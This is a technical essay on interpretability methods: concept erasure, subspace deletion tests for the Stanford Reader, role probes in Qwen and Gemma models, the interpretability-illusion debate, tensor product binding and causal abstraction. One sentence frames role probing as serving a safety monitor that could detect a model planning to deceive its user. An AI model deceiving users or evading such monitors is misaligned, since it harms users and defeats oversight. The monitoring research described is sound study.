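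The choice of erasure method can change the conclusion. When *LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT with 18 classes, its least-squares eraser removed 17 dimensions, while the iterative method removed 360. The iterative method did the most damage at layer 6, and the least-squares eraser at layer 11. In another experiment, erasing part of speech at every layer of LLaMA-7B with the same eraser raised the model's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while a cruder eraser raised it to 3.24. An experimenter who used only the cruder eraser would have overestimated how much the model depends on part of speech.

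Information can remain even when the averages are equal. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that this kind of erasure hides a concept across the whole dataset but not within each category of the task. This is a serious gap for binding. Suppose the hidden state at entity24 were v when it received something and −v when it gave something, with the signs reversed for entity52. If the two roles were equally common, both entities would average to zero and the eraser would remove nothing, yet anyone who knew the role could still read off the identifier. The uniform inner products at mentions rule out such an extreme code in the Stanford Reader, but a weaker version could exist alongside the identifier's ordinary code. Fitting the eraser separately for each role would reveal it.

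### A two-way test for the Stanford Reader

If the predication hypothesis is correct, deleting subspace E should leave the attention intact but reduce the choice among candidates to chance. Deleting subspace S should destroy the attention's match with the question but preserve the link from each position to its entity.

The output embeddings may span all 128 dimensions, so we can replace E with the span of the differences between the output embeddings of one passage's candidates. With 26 candidates, this span has at most 25 dimensions, and the remaining 103 or more can replace S.

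| Deleted | Attention | Candidate chosen | Expected accuracy on CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | matches the question | the one with most attention | about 73% |
| E | unchanged | arbitrary | about 4% |
| S | equal at every position | the one with most mentions | about 33% |

The last figure is far above 4% because equal attention makes the reader tend to choose the most frequent entity, which is often the right answer on CNN. Accuracy alone would therefore be misleading. It is better to add up the attention over each candidate's mentions, as the Attention Sum Reader does. If the candidate with the largest sum were still the right answer about as often after E is deleted, the information that matches positions to questions would have survived.

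As with the swap of entity parts, however, the effect on the candidates' scores follows from the choice of directions, and only the attention could surprise the experimenter. After deletion, the attention score at position t is

(I − UUᵀ)h_t · W h_q = h_t · (I − UUᵀ)W h_q

so deleting E has the same effect on attention as deleting the E part of W h_q. If W h_q has no such part, the attention stays exactly the same when E goes and becomes completely even when S goes. Both deletions then measure a single fact about W h_q.

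For an independent test, the experimenter could use least-squares erasure, fitted to identifier labels for E and to verb-and-role labels for S. The number of labels has to be small, because an eraser fitted to the 200 verb-and-role labels suggested for the probe could remove all 128 dimensions, while one fitted to the contrast between "received applause" and "gave applause" would remove only one. The eraser would also remove information about neighbouring words if those words predict the role, so the fitting data should include equal numbers of mentions in each role with the same neighbouring words.

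Wang and colleagues do not report deleting either subspace. A mixed result would be informative, though its meaning would depend on which part failed:

- If deleting E also changed the attention, W h_q would overlap with the identifier directions, perhaps to rule out entities that the question names.
- If the choice among candidates stayed above chance after the independent eraser had removed E, the reader would be using identifier information that the eraser missed.
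- If deleting the contrast between receiving and giving did not affect the attention on applause questions, the reader would be matching them by some other cue.
- If each deletion damaged both the attention and the choice, and did so more than random deletions, the two kinds of information would share directions, and the orthogonal division would be wrong. The hidden states could still contain a predicate and an entity in a less tidy form.

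### Agents and patients in three language models

In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on much larger networks. They used sentences such as "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The lawyer treated the doctor", which contain the same words but swap the agent (who acts) and the patient (who is acted on). They also varied the word order, for example with passives, so that a word's position did not reveal its role.

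Dawlah and colleagues tested the "J-space", a subspace that Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the J-space has a direction that on average makes the model more likely to produce that word later. The J-space part of a hidden state is the best approximation to that state using only a few of these directions. Dawlah and colleagues wanted to know whether a safety monitor that reads this part could distinguish a model that plans to deceive a user from a user who plans to deceive the model.

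They trained linear probes to tell agents from patients using the full hidden state, the J-space part (16 directions), the part outside J-space, and a random 16-dimensional subspace. The random subspace is necessary because a probe on thousands of dimensions has a large advantage over one on 16. The ranges in the table cover Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT, and chance is 0.5.

| Probe input | Last word, same word pairs | Last word, new word pair | Entity word, new word pair |
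|---|---|---|---|
| Full hidden state | 0.975–0.989 | 0.283 | 0.594–0.644 |
| Everything outside the J-space part | 0.949–0.984 | 0.281 | 0.603–0.626 |
| Random subspace | 0.589–0.643 | below 0.5 | 0.575–0.713 |
| J-space part | 0.573–0.587 | 0.320 | 0.510–0.524 |

In the first column, the role is almost perfectly readable from the full hidden state and barely readable from the J-space part. Most of that gap comes from the J-space part's size, since the random subspace scores only 0.056 higher on Qwen and 0.016 higher on the two Gemma models.

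The second column undermines the high scores in the first. When Dawlah and colleagues trained the probe on pairs such as doctor and nurse and tested it on another pair, such as driver and passenger, its accuracy at the last word fell well below chance. They attribute this to the probing set-up, because the drop occurred for every input. Whatever the cause, a probe that is right 28% of the time on a two-way choice would be right 72% of the time with its answers reversed. The probe had learned a direction that separates the roles in the training pairs but points the wrong way for the new pair. The near-ceiling accuracy in the first column therefore doesn't show that the models have a general direction for "agent".

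At the entity word, the full hidden state supports some transfer to new pairs, but on Qwen it scored 0.594, while a random 16-dimensional subspace scored 0.713. This is weak evidence for a role code that works across entities, which the predication hypothesis requires.

Dawlah and colleagues also steered the models. On Gemma-3-12B, pushing along a fitted direction raised or lowered the log-odds of naming an entity as the agent by nearly 1, while a random push of the same size hardly changed them. But the push changed the difference between sentences in which the entity was the agent and sentences in which it was the patient no more than a push toward an entity absent from the sentence did. This is unsurprising, because they fitted the direction by averaging, across sentences of both roles, the directions that most favour one answer word over the other. The push should therefore favour "doctor"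 whoever did the treating.

A bigger problem with the steering result is that the edits failed a check of their strength. Dawlah and colleagues swapped the J-space components of two words, such as "doctor" and "nurse", which should have raised the probability of the second word by at least 0.05. The largest rise in any model was 0.0048. As they acknowledge, the direction may be irrelevant to binding, or the edit may have been too weak.

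Their ablation deleted the ten most active J-space directions. They then calculated a "deficit", the share of the model's margin lost on questions about roles minus the share lost on questions about which participant fits a profession. The deficit is meant to separate damage to binding from general damage.

| Model, ablated at the entity word | Role accuracy before | Role accuracy after | Deficit | Deficit, random subspace |
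|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.790 | 0.768 | 0.014 | −0.009 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.883 | 0.736 | 0.273 | 0.101 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 0.990 | 0.740 | 0.275 | 0.006 |

Dawlah and colleagues count only Gemma-3-27B-IT as showing damage to binding. Gemma-3-12B has almost the same deficit, but its result is hard to interpret because it failed their requirement that the two kinds of question be about equally hard. The null results are weaker evidence than they claim. They argue that these results are trustworthy because the positive result shows the ablation can detect binding, but another model could keep the same information at a different layer or outside the ten deleted directions. Gemma-3-27B-IT is also larger than Gemma-3-12B and is the only one of the three models trained to follow instructions, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

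The J-space directions resemble the Stanford Reader's output embeddings, since both are defined by their effect on the answer. The missing probe experiment could therefore also test the E part of the reader's hidden states separately from the rest. If the predication hypothesis is right, a role probe on the E part should do no better than one on a random subspace of equal size, and a probe on the rest should do about as well as one on the full state. The probes would need to be tested on new combinations of entity and role, given how the earlier probes did on new word pairs.

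### Edits that create the effect they seem to find

Even a successful edit can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output using three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

Only the third unit carries the signal, since the first varies with the input but has no connection to the output, and the second is connected to the output but is always 0.

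The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the first two units. Copying the part along v from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. The network therefore seems to store x along v, but neither unit passes on x in normal operation. The output changes because the edit uses variation in the disconnected unit to activate the dormant one. Deletion has the same problem. For x = 5, deleting the part along v changes the hidden state from (5, 0, 5) to (2.5, −2.5, 5), and the output falls to 0.

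Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence about Mary and John going to a store that ends "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model has to answer "Mary". They trained a direction in one feed-forward layer to transfer information about which name came first. Copying activations along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. The reduction fell to 13.5% when they left out the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore. Copying the entire layer's activations slightly increased the preference for the right name, so the layer as a whole was not passing on the information that the direction had seemed to carry.

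By contrast, copying along a direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, reduced the preference by 140.7%, on average reversing it. Leaving out the component that does not affect the relevant attention heads made little difference, with the reduction still at 127.5%.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that hidden states naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a sound explanation may also have a disconnected component. They apply the test to the third unit in the toy network, which carries the signal. The component of (0, 0, 1) that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that copying along it from x = 5 to x = 1 gives an output of only 1.8, or 20% of the full effect, so the test wrongly rejects this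 unit.

This counterexample depends on leaving that component at its reduced length. The copying formula assumes a direction of length 1, and stretching (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length makes the output 5, so the third unit passes. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that stretching it would make the apparent illusion larger, but the arithmetic gives the opposite result. But the misleading direction v also passes, because its readable component points the same way. With only one output, the toy network can't show whether the test separates good directions from bad ones. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the network's hidden units can turn the misleading direction into the faithful one.

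Wu and colleagues' objections to the GPT-2 evidence are stronger. The feed-forward direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. The model's preference for the right name can fall by a large percentage without changing its answer. For example, lowering that name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the preference, but the model still chooses it. Makelov and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so a single component can matter without reversing the answer by itself.

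Wu and colleagues also object that, in a separate experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated each direction on the same single pair of facts. A direction trained this way could learn only to produce one particular answer. This objection does not apply to the name experiment, which used new names and sentence templates for evaluation.

Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment and also found a strong effect in the residual stream (70% of answers changed as predicted) and a weak one in the feed-forward layer (4%). The two groups disagree mostly about what to call the weak effect.

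### Controls for a claim about a subspace

In the Stanford Reader, an experimenter can identify exactly which hidden-state directions are disconnected, meaning that they don't affect the answer. For one question, the hidden states affect the answer only through their inner products with W h_q and with the differences between the candidates' output embeddings. With 26 candidates, these vectors span at most 26 of the 128 dimensions, so at least 102 have no effect on that answer. A direction trained on one question could easily combine components from both subspaces, so that an edit along it changes the answer using variation that normally has no effect on it. The experimenter should therefore fit each direction on many questions, evaluate it on passages with new combinations of entity and role, and repeat the edit after removing the direction's disconnected component.

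The random control should match the real edit in size as well as in number of dimensions. In the Qwen ablation, deleting the J-space directions changed the hidden state about five times as much as deleting random ones. The J-space deletion did no special damage to binding, but if it had, the size of the edit could have been the reason. In the Stanford Reader, deleting a random 25-dimensional subspace would reduce the average inner product at mentions from 10.66 to about 8.6, which should leave most answers unchanged. If deleting E shortened the hidden state more than this random deletion did, the experimenter would need random edits that shortened it by the same amount as deleting E.

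Dawlah and colleagues' failed strength check shows why a null result needs a positive control. The Stanford Reader has a guaranteed one, because deleting the single direction W h_q makes the attention exactly even. Researchers can then report the effect of deleting S on the attention as a fraction of this maximum.

Finally, the experimenter can restore what the ablation is supposed to remove, as Elazar and colleagues did with their labels. After deleting S, this means restoring the original attention weights. If S mattered only for choosing positions, accuracy should then recover from about 33% to about 73%. After deleting E, restoring the weights should not improve accuracy, because the reader would attend to the right mention but lack the information to identify its entity.

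## When a distributed representation counts as symbolic

Suppose a probe could decode both the predicate Φ ("received applause") and the entity c ("entity24") from the hidden state at entity24. That would not establish the predication claim, which is that the vector represents Φ[c], the statement that entity24 received applause. A probe could also find Φ and c in a vector that merely listed "gave", "received", "entity24" and "entity52" in no order, but that vector would not show which person received the applause.

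Cognitive scientists argued about what such a list lacks long before anyone built a neural reader.

### Constituents and systematicity

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn gave the classic answer in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), an attack on the neural-network models of the time. They argued that a complex representation in a symbol system has constituents. Whenever the system contains "John loves the girl", it also contains "John", "loves" and "the girl", and its rules operate on these parts according to their places in the structure. A network could instead have one unit for "John loves the girl" and another for "the girl loves John". These units would have no parts in common, even though an experimenter's labels for them share words.

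Fodor and Pylyshyn's main argument was about systematicity. People who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. A symbol system explains this, since both thoughts use the same parts and the same rule of combination. In a network with one unit per thought, either unit could exist without the other. They accepted that someone could build a systematic network, but argued that it would just implement a symbol system.

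The reshuffling of entity names explains why the Stanford Reader would treat entities systematically, since anything a training passage states about entity24 may be about entity52 the next time. Fodor and Pylyshyn would probably object that the systematicity comes from the data, because the same architecture could learn a separate code for every pair of a name and a property if the names were fixed. That objection matters for a theory of the human mind, which has to explain why thought is systematic, but it matters less here because the predication claim is about the trained network, wherever its structure came from.

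A bigger limitation is that reshuffling exchanges only entities, never predicates such as "gave" and "received", so it puts no comparable pressure on the model to represent predicates in a reusable way.

### Tensor products

Paul Smolensky replied in *Tensor Product Variable Binding* (1990) that a network can represent a structure with parts even if every part is spread over all its units. He described a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler. In the applause sentence, the roles are giver and receiver, and the fillers are entity52 and entity24. Each role and each filler has a vector. The tensor product r ⊗ f is the grid of all products of an entry of r with an entry of f, with one row per entry of r. The whole structure is the sum of these grids:

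Σ_i r_i ⊗ f_i

Let the receiver role be (1, 1), the giver role (1, −1), entity24 (1, 0) and entity52 (0, 1). The table compares this scheme with simply adding the four vectors.

| | Entity24 received, entity52 gave | Entity52 received, entity24 gave |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the four vectors | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Sum of tensor products, first row | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Sum of tensor products, second row | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |
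| Answer to "who received?" | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |

The plain sum is the same in both cases, a criticism that Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, also makes of averaging word embeddings to represent a phrase. The tensor products distinguish the two cases. Multiplying each row of the grid by the matching entry of the receiver role and adding the results gives twice the vector of the receiving entity. The factor of 2 is the squared length of the role vector.

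The roles don't have to be perpendicular. If the giver role were (1, 0), the same query would return (2, 1), which is mostly entity24 with some of entity52. Querying with (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the giver role, would recover entity24 exactly. Every role has a query that recovers its entity exactly, as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

If predicate vectors have 66 dimensions and entity vectors have 62, their tensor product has 4,092 dimensions, compared with 128 if the vectors are concatenated.

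Unlike a written sentence, the finished grid contains no copy of entity24, only numbers from which one can calculate it. A defender of the classical view can still object on these grounds. But the same calculation works for every entity in every role, so it explains systematicity without a separate unit for each statement.

### The reader's score as a memory

*On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) argues that neural networks generalise poorly because they can't flexibly combine information that is spread across the network. It divides this binding problem into three tasks: separating the input into entities, representing the entities without mixing them up, and combining them into new structures.

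In the CNN dataset, identifiers already separate the entities and few questions require combining statements, so a model's success there is weak evidence that it has solved the binding problem in general.

Within one position, the predicate and the entity share a vector, so no tensor product is needed to pair them. The passage vector o blends the positions, so it keeps the pairing only if the attention has already selected a single position. But the reader's score can also be written in a form that preserves every pairing before anything is selected.

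Leave out the softmax and W again. The score is

score(c) = Σ_t (h_q · h_t)(h_t · e_o(c)) = h_qᵀ (Σ_t h_t h_tᵀ) e_o(c)

The term h_t h_tᵀ is the tensor product of h_t with itself, so the matrix in brackets is a sum of tensor products over the whole passage. Now apply the direct-sum hypothesis, with h_t = [s(Φ_t), s(c_t)]. The matrix then has four blocks, which pair predicates with predicates, predicates with entities, entities with predicates, and entities with entities. The question vector has only a predicate part and the output embedding only an entity part, so together they select one block:

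score(c) = s(Ψ)ᵀ (Σ_t s(Φ_t) s(c_t)ᵀ) s(c)

This is Smolensky's formula with the predicate as the role and the entity as the filler. The passage becomes a memory that the reader queries with a predicate, and the result is a blend of the entities the predicate applies to. In the four-dimensional applause example, this block has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) if entity52 applauded entity24, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) if entity24 applauded entity52. The predicate-predicate and entity-entity blocks are the same either way, so only the mixed blocks record which entity applauded which.

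The first formula is true of any vectors, including the hidden states of an untrained network, so it is not evidence for the hypothesis. The second depends on the division into predicates and entities, but it assumes that division. The neural reader also computes the attention and then the passage vector without ever building the matrix, which would have 16,384 entries for a hidden size of 128.

Restoring W only changes the query from h_q to W h_q, but restoring the softmax matters more. Wang and colleagues use the unnormalised score as a simplification and note that practical readers use a softmax. A position's softmax weight is not proportional to its match with the question, so no fixed matrix for the passage can produce the trained reader's scores for every question.

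The linear memory and the softmax can give different answers. Suppose the right entity has one mention, which matches the question with a score of 10, and another entity has eleven mentions that each match with a score of 1. If every mention has the same entity product, the linear memory gives the right entity 10 and the other 11, so it picks the wrong one. With a softmax, the single good match gets about 8,100 times the weight of each poor match, so the right entity scores far higher. The trained reader therefore depends much more on first selecting a position than the memory formula suggests. The formula shows that the reader's design can retrieve an entity by its predicate if the hidden states have the right parts, but not whether they have them.

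### Fitting tensor products to recurrent networks

One can also test for a tensor product directly by building one and checking whether it can replace a trained network's vectors. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues did this in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (2018), using GRU networks that encoded up to six digits in a single vector, which a decoder then turned into an output sequence.

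McCoy and colleagues treated the digits as fillers and tried six schemes for the roles. A digit's role could be its place counted from the left, its place counted from the right, both places together, its two neighbours, its position in a tree, or the same role for every digit. The last scheme is a bag of words, which records the digits but not their order. For each scheme, they learned the role vectors, filler vectors and final linear map that best approximated the encoder's output. They then passed this approximation to the original decoder, without retraining it, and measured how often the decoder still produced the right sequence.

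| Task | From left | From right | Both places | Neighbours | Tree | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the digits | 87% | 11% | 99% | 28% | 25% | 0% |
| Reverse them | 6% | 99% | 100% | 18% | 20% | 0% |
| Sort them | 90% | 90% | 92% | 88% | 89% | 89% |
| Alternate between the two ends | 27% | 18% | 99% | 63% | 36% | 0% |

The 99% for repeating digits is impressive because the decoder had never received these substitute vectors. For sorting, a tensor product with both places as roles scores 92%, but this is weak evidence of structure because a bag of words scores 89%. Sorting depends only on which digits occur, so the network didn't need to keep their order.

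These figures are for encoders and decoders that run in one direction. When both were bidirectional, none of the six schemes fitted well. These bidirectional networks repeated only 83% of the sequences correctly, and McCoy and colleagues suggest that splitting the 60 hidden units between the two directions may have left too few for each. The Stanford Reader's encoder is also bidirectional, but it produces a separate vector for every position and has no decoder, so this result doesn't directly apply to it.

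McCoy and colleagues then tried four encoders trained on real sentences. In most cases, a bag of words approximated the encoders' vectors almost as well as the structured schemes did. For InferSent, a bidirectional LSTM trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the error was 0.19 with a bag of words and 0.16 with tree roles, where random vectors have an error of 1. Structure mattered more in some tests, such as one using the tree-based encoder SPINN and a classifier that judged whether one sentence followed from another. The classifier's predictions matched those it made from the original vectors in 76% of cases with tree roles, but in only 58% with a bag of words. On three other tasks, the matches averaged 76% with tree roles and 74% with a bag of words.

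Earlier work concludes that recurrent networks seem to learn compositional representations only when the task requires them. Models trained on the CNN dataset may therefore not have learned them, because its questions seldom require much structure.

The same method would work on the Stanford Reader. The experimenter would replace the hidden states at entity mentions with fitted vectors and record how many answers stay the same. If the direct-sum hypothesis is right, the sum of a predicate vector and an entity vector should be enough, and a tensor product of the two should fit no better on new passages. A third version would use the neighbouring words instead of the predicate, like the neighbour roles in the table. If this version did as well, word matching would explain the result.

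### Attributing a proposition to a network

Even a good fit does not show that a hidden state represents a proposition. Chalmers distinguishes finding concepts in a network from finding propositions. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". He also asks what attitude the system has to the proposition, since having an outcome as a goal is very different from believing that it has happened.

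A similar problem could arise with a news article reporting that entity24 denied having received any applause. The hidden state at entity24 could contain "received applause" and "entity24" in completely separate parts, even though the article doesn't state that he received any. For the state to represent what the article states, the predicate part would have to differ from the one for an article reporting that he did receive applause.

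Chalmers describes two conditions that most theories of mental content use in some form. The first is information, meaning that a state varies with the thing it represents. For example, a neuron that fires when an edge is present carries information about edges. The second is use, meaning that the state affects later processing in a suitable way. He reports that many people think neither condition is enough for a complete theory. Probes can test whether a model's hidden states carry information about something, and interventions can test whether later processing uses that information.

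Chalmers also criticises standard probes for giving no special role to the structure of a proposition. He says experimenters must train a new probe for each proposition, whereas separate readouts for the parts, plus a way to match them, could cover every combination. This is a little unfair to Li and colleagues, whose work is one of his examples. They used the same probe for every proposition, though it did take each proposition as a single averaged vector. Chalmers says propositional probes, which first find names and attributes and then match them, partly solve the problem.

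Compositional structure helps in finding a system's attitudes to propositions, but Chalmers doesn't require it for a system to have them. He counts even a thermostat as having a generalised attitude to a proposition such as "the temperature is 60 degrees", although it presumably has no separate part for "temperature". A neural reader could therefore represent that entity24 received applause with one indivisible code. Wang and colleagues make a stronger claim, because they also specify what the parts of the representation are.

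*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) adds a third condition, the possibility of misrepresentation, to information and use. Chalmers treats this third condition as a test that a theory of content should pass, not as something that determines the content.

The choice between predicates and word matching is clearer when the reader makes a mistake. Suppose it wrongly answers "entity31" in the earlier training camp example. We could conclude that its hidden state at entity31 misrepresents entity31 as having received applause. We could equally conclude that the state correctly records the next word, and that the reader uses this record to answer questions. On the second description, the state contains no mistake. To call it a misrepresentation, we need a reason beyond this one answer to describe the reader as tracking predicates.

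### Mappings that fit any network

Causal abstraction is an attempt to make such descriptions testable. An experimenter proposes an algorithm, maps parts of the network to the algorithm's variables, and changes both in corresponding ways. If the network's output always changes as the algorithm's does, the network counts as implementing the algorithm.

Whether a distributed representation counts as symbolic depends largely on which mappings the experimenter may use to match the network to an algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no restriction on the mapping, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs it. The proof assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, that every layer preserves all information about the input and can produce every output, and that the network has enough suitable parts for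 the algorithm's variables.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a network uses an arbitrary number for each of four statements.

| | Entity24 | Entity52 |
|---|---|---|
| Received applause | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Gave applause | 0.4 | 0.2 |

With this table, an experimenter can convert 0.1 into the pair "received applause, entity24", replace entity24 with entity52, and convert the new pair into 0.7. The network then behaves as if entity52 had received the applause. Every such swap succeeds, although the four numbers have no parts in common. Only the table separates predicates from entities. A simple additive code would fail on these numbers, because changing entity24 to entity52 adds 0.6 in the first row and subtracts 0.2 in the second.

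Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible mappings. In their main language task, which is the kind Makelov and colleagues used with Mary and John, the model has to name the person receiving something. The algorithm has one internal variable, the order in which the names appear. With a non-linear mapping, swapping this variable worked perfectly even in language models with random weights, and it largely worked in the two smallest trained models, which had never learned the task. In a separate experiment on comparing pairs of objects, a small untrained network reached more than 80%.

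Despite the perfect score, accuracy was low when the test used names that were absent from the mapping's training data. A lookup table would fail in the same way, since it has no entry for a new name. Sutter and colleagues say their theorem involves an extreme form of overfitting and argue that generalisation should be central to such tests. But the learned mappings did work on new sentences in the ordinary tests, so a held-out set is not enough unless it contains new combinations or new entities.

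They advise using linear mappings if there is reason to think the network encodes the relevant features linearly. In a model with 410 million parameters, linear mappings followed the model's own accuracy more closely during training. But they admit they can't formally justify preferring linear mappings for this reason.

Geiger and colleagues accept that implementation is relative to a set of permitted mappings, and they show why it isn't obvious which set to choose. In their example, a circuit takes two pairs of objects and answers yes if both pairs match or neither does. One circuit compares the first pair, compares the second pair, and then compares the results. Another compares the first pair and then works out the final answer directly from all four objects. No component of this circuit stores whether the second pair matches, but one can calculate it, because the second pair matches exactly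 when the first comparison and the final answer agree. Suitable changes to the circuit even have the same effects as setting the missing comparison by hand. But these changes replace whole functions, while an ordinary activation swap replaces only values.

They also report that a network trained on this task needed only a modest mapping. Rotating the hidden space revealed the comparisons, which didn't correspond to individual units. We can't assume that a linear mapping will always work, because small recurrent networks trained to repeat symbols have learned clearly non-linear codes.

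The Stanford Reader's architecture gives a better reason for the restriction. Its final hidden states affect the answer only through inner products, so the model couldn't use a predicate that no inner product could detect. A non-linear mapping might reveal how the recurrent network computed the predicate earlier, but it wouldn't explain how the model chose an answer.

This restriction doesn't remove every false match. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some linear mappings also find spurious variables by linking features that have no causal connection. In one example, a mapping makes the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb is singular or plural. The paper adds that such a result doesn't prove the proposed variable is absent, since the network might encode it in another form. A mapping fitted to a reading-comprehension model could similarly link a cue such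 as word order to the answer, making the cue look like the predicate.

### Five criteria

These arguments suggest five criteria for saying that a hidden state represents Φ[c]. Each needs some care, because a literal version would accept states that don't represent Φ[c] or exclude states that do.

The state should have separable parts, so that one can change the entity without changing the predicate. Agreement under interventions doesn't guarantee this. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a network and an algorithm can match exactly without the match showing where the network represents each variable. But requiring separate directions would exclude tensor products, which are a clear example of structured representations. In the example with the roles (1, 1) and (1, −1), replacing entity24 with entity52 changes the grid in one direction for the receiver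 and in a perpendicular direction for the giver, so there is no single "entity direction". A fairer requirement is that one fixed operation can replace the entity whatever the predicate is. Exchanging the two columns of the grid does this. The direct-sum hypothesis is a special case, in which replacing the entity always adds the same vector.

The same predicate code should also work in new combinations, but it is hard to find one that the reader hasn't seen in training. Even if "entity24 received applause" is left out of a probe's training data, reshuffling has probably shown the reader many such combinations. A proper test would require retraining the reader with a restricted reshuffle that never assigns entity24 to anyone who received applause. Success on that test would rule out a separate code for each pair, but the reader could still be matching words.

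Testing for sensitivity to roles deals with part of that problem. The representation of "entity52 gave entity24 applause" should differ from the representation of the same sentence with the two people swapped. Sensitivity to word order could be enough to pass this test, because "the entity just after 'gave'" is itself a role in the sense that McCoy and colleagues use. So the test also needs sentences that describe the same event differently, such as "entity24 received applause from entity52" and "entity24 was applauded by entity52". The state at entity24 should match the question equally well in each. Roles are irrelevant to some predicates, such as having a 75th birthday, so a failure would be evidence against the representation of relations, but not necessarily against all predication.

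Causal use is hard to define because a reader uses little of what a passage states to answer any one question. If a state had to affect the actual answer to count as representing a fact, the reader would represent that entity24 received applause only when someone asked about it. That would be odd, since the Stanford Reader encodes the passage without the question. It makes more sense to require that the state would affect the answer to a suitable question. The experimenter then has to write questions about facts that the CNN bullet points leave out, and these may differ from the questions used in training. A failure could therefore mean either that the reader doesn't encode the fact or that it can't process the question.

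Finally, the predicate account should have an advantage over a simpler one, such as a bag of words or a record of the neighbours. Neither simplicity nor accuracy gives a neutral way to compare the two accounts. Any reader makes mistakes, and an account that includes them all will fit the reader's past answers better than one based on predicates. Geiger and colleagues suggest that a simpler algorithm may still be the better explanation if it leads to better predictions. Both accounts would then have to predict the reader's answers to new questions, including those it gets wrong, before the experimenter runs it.
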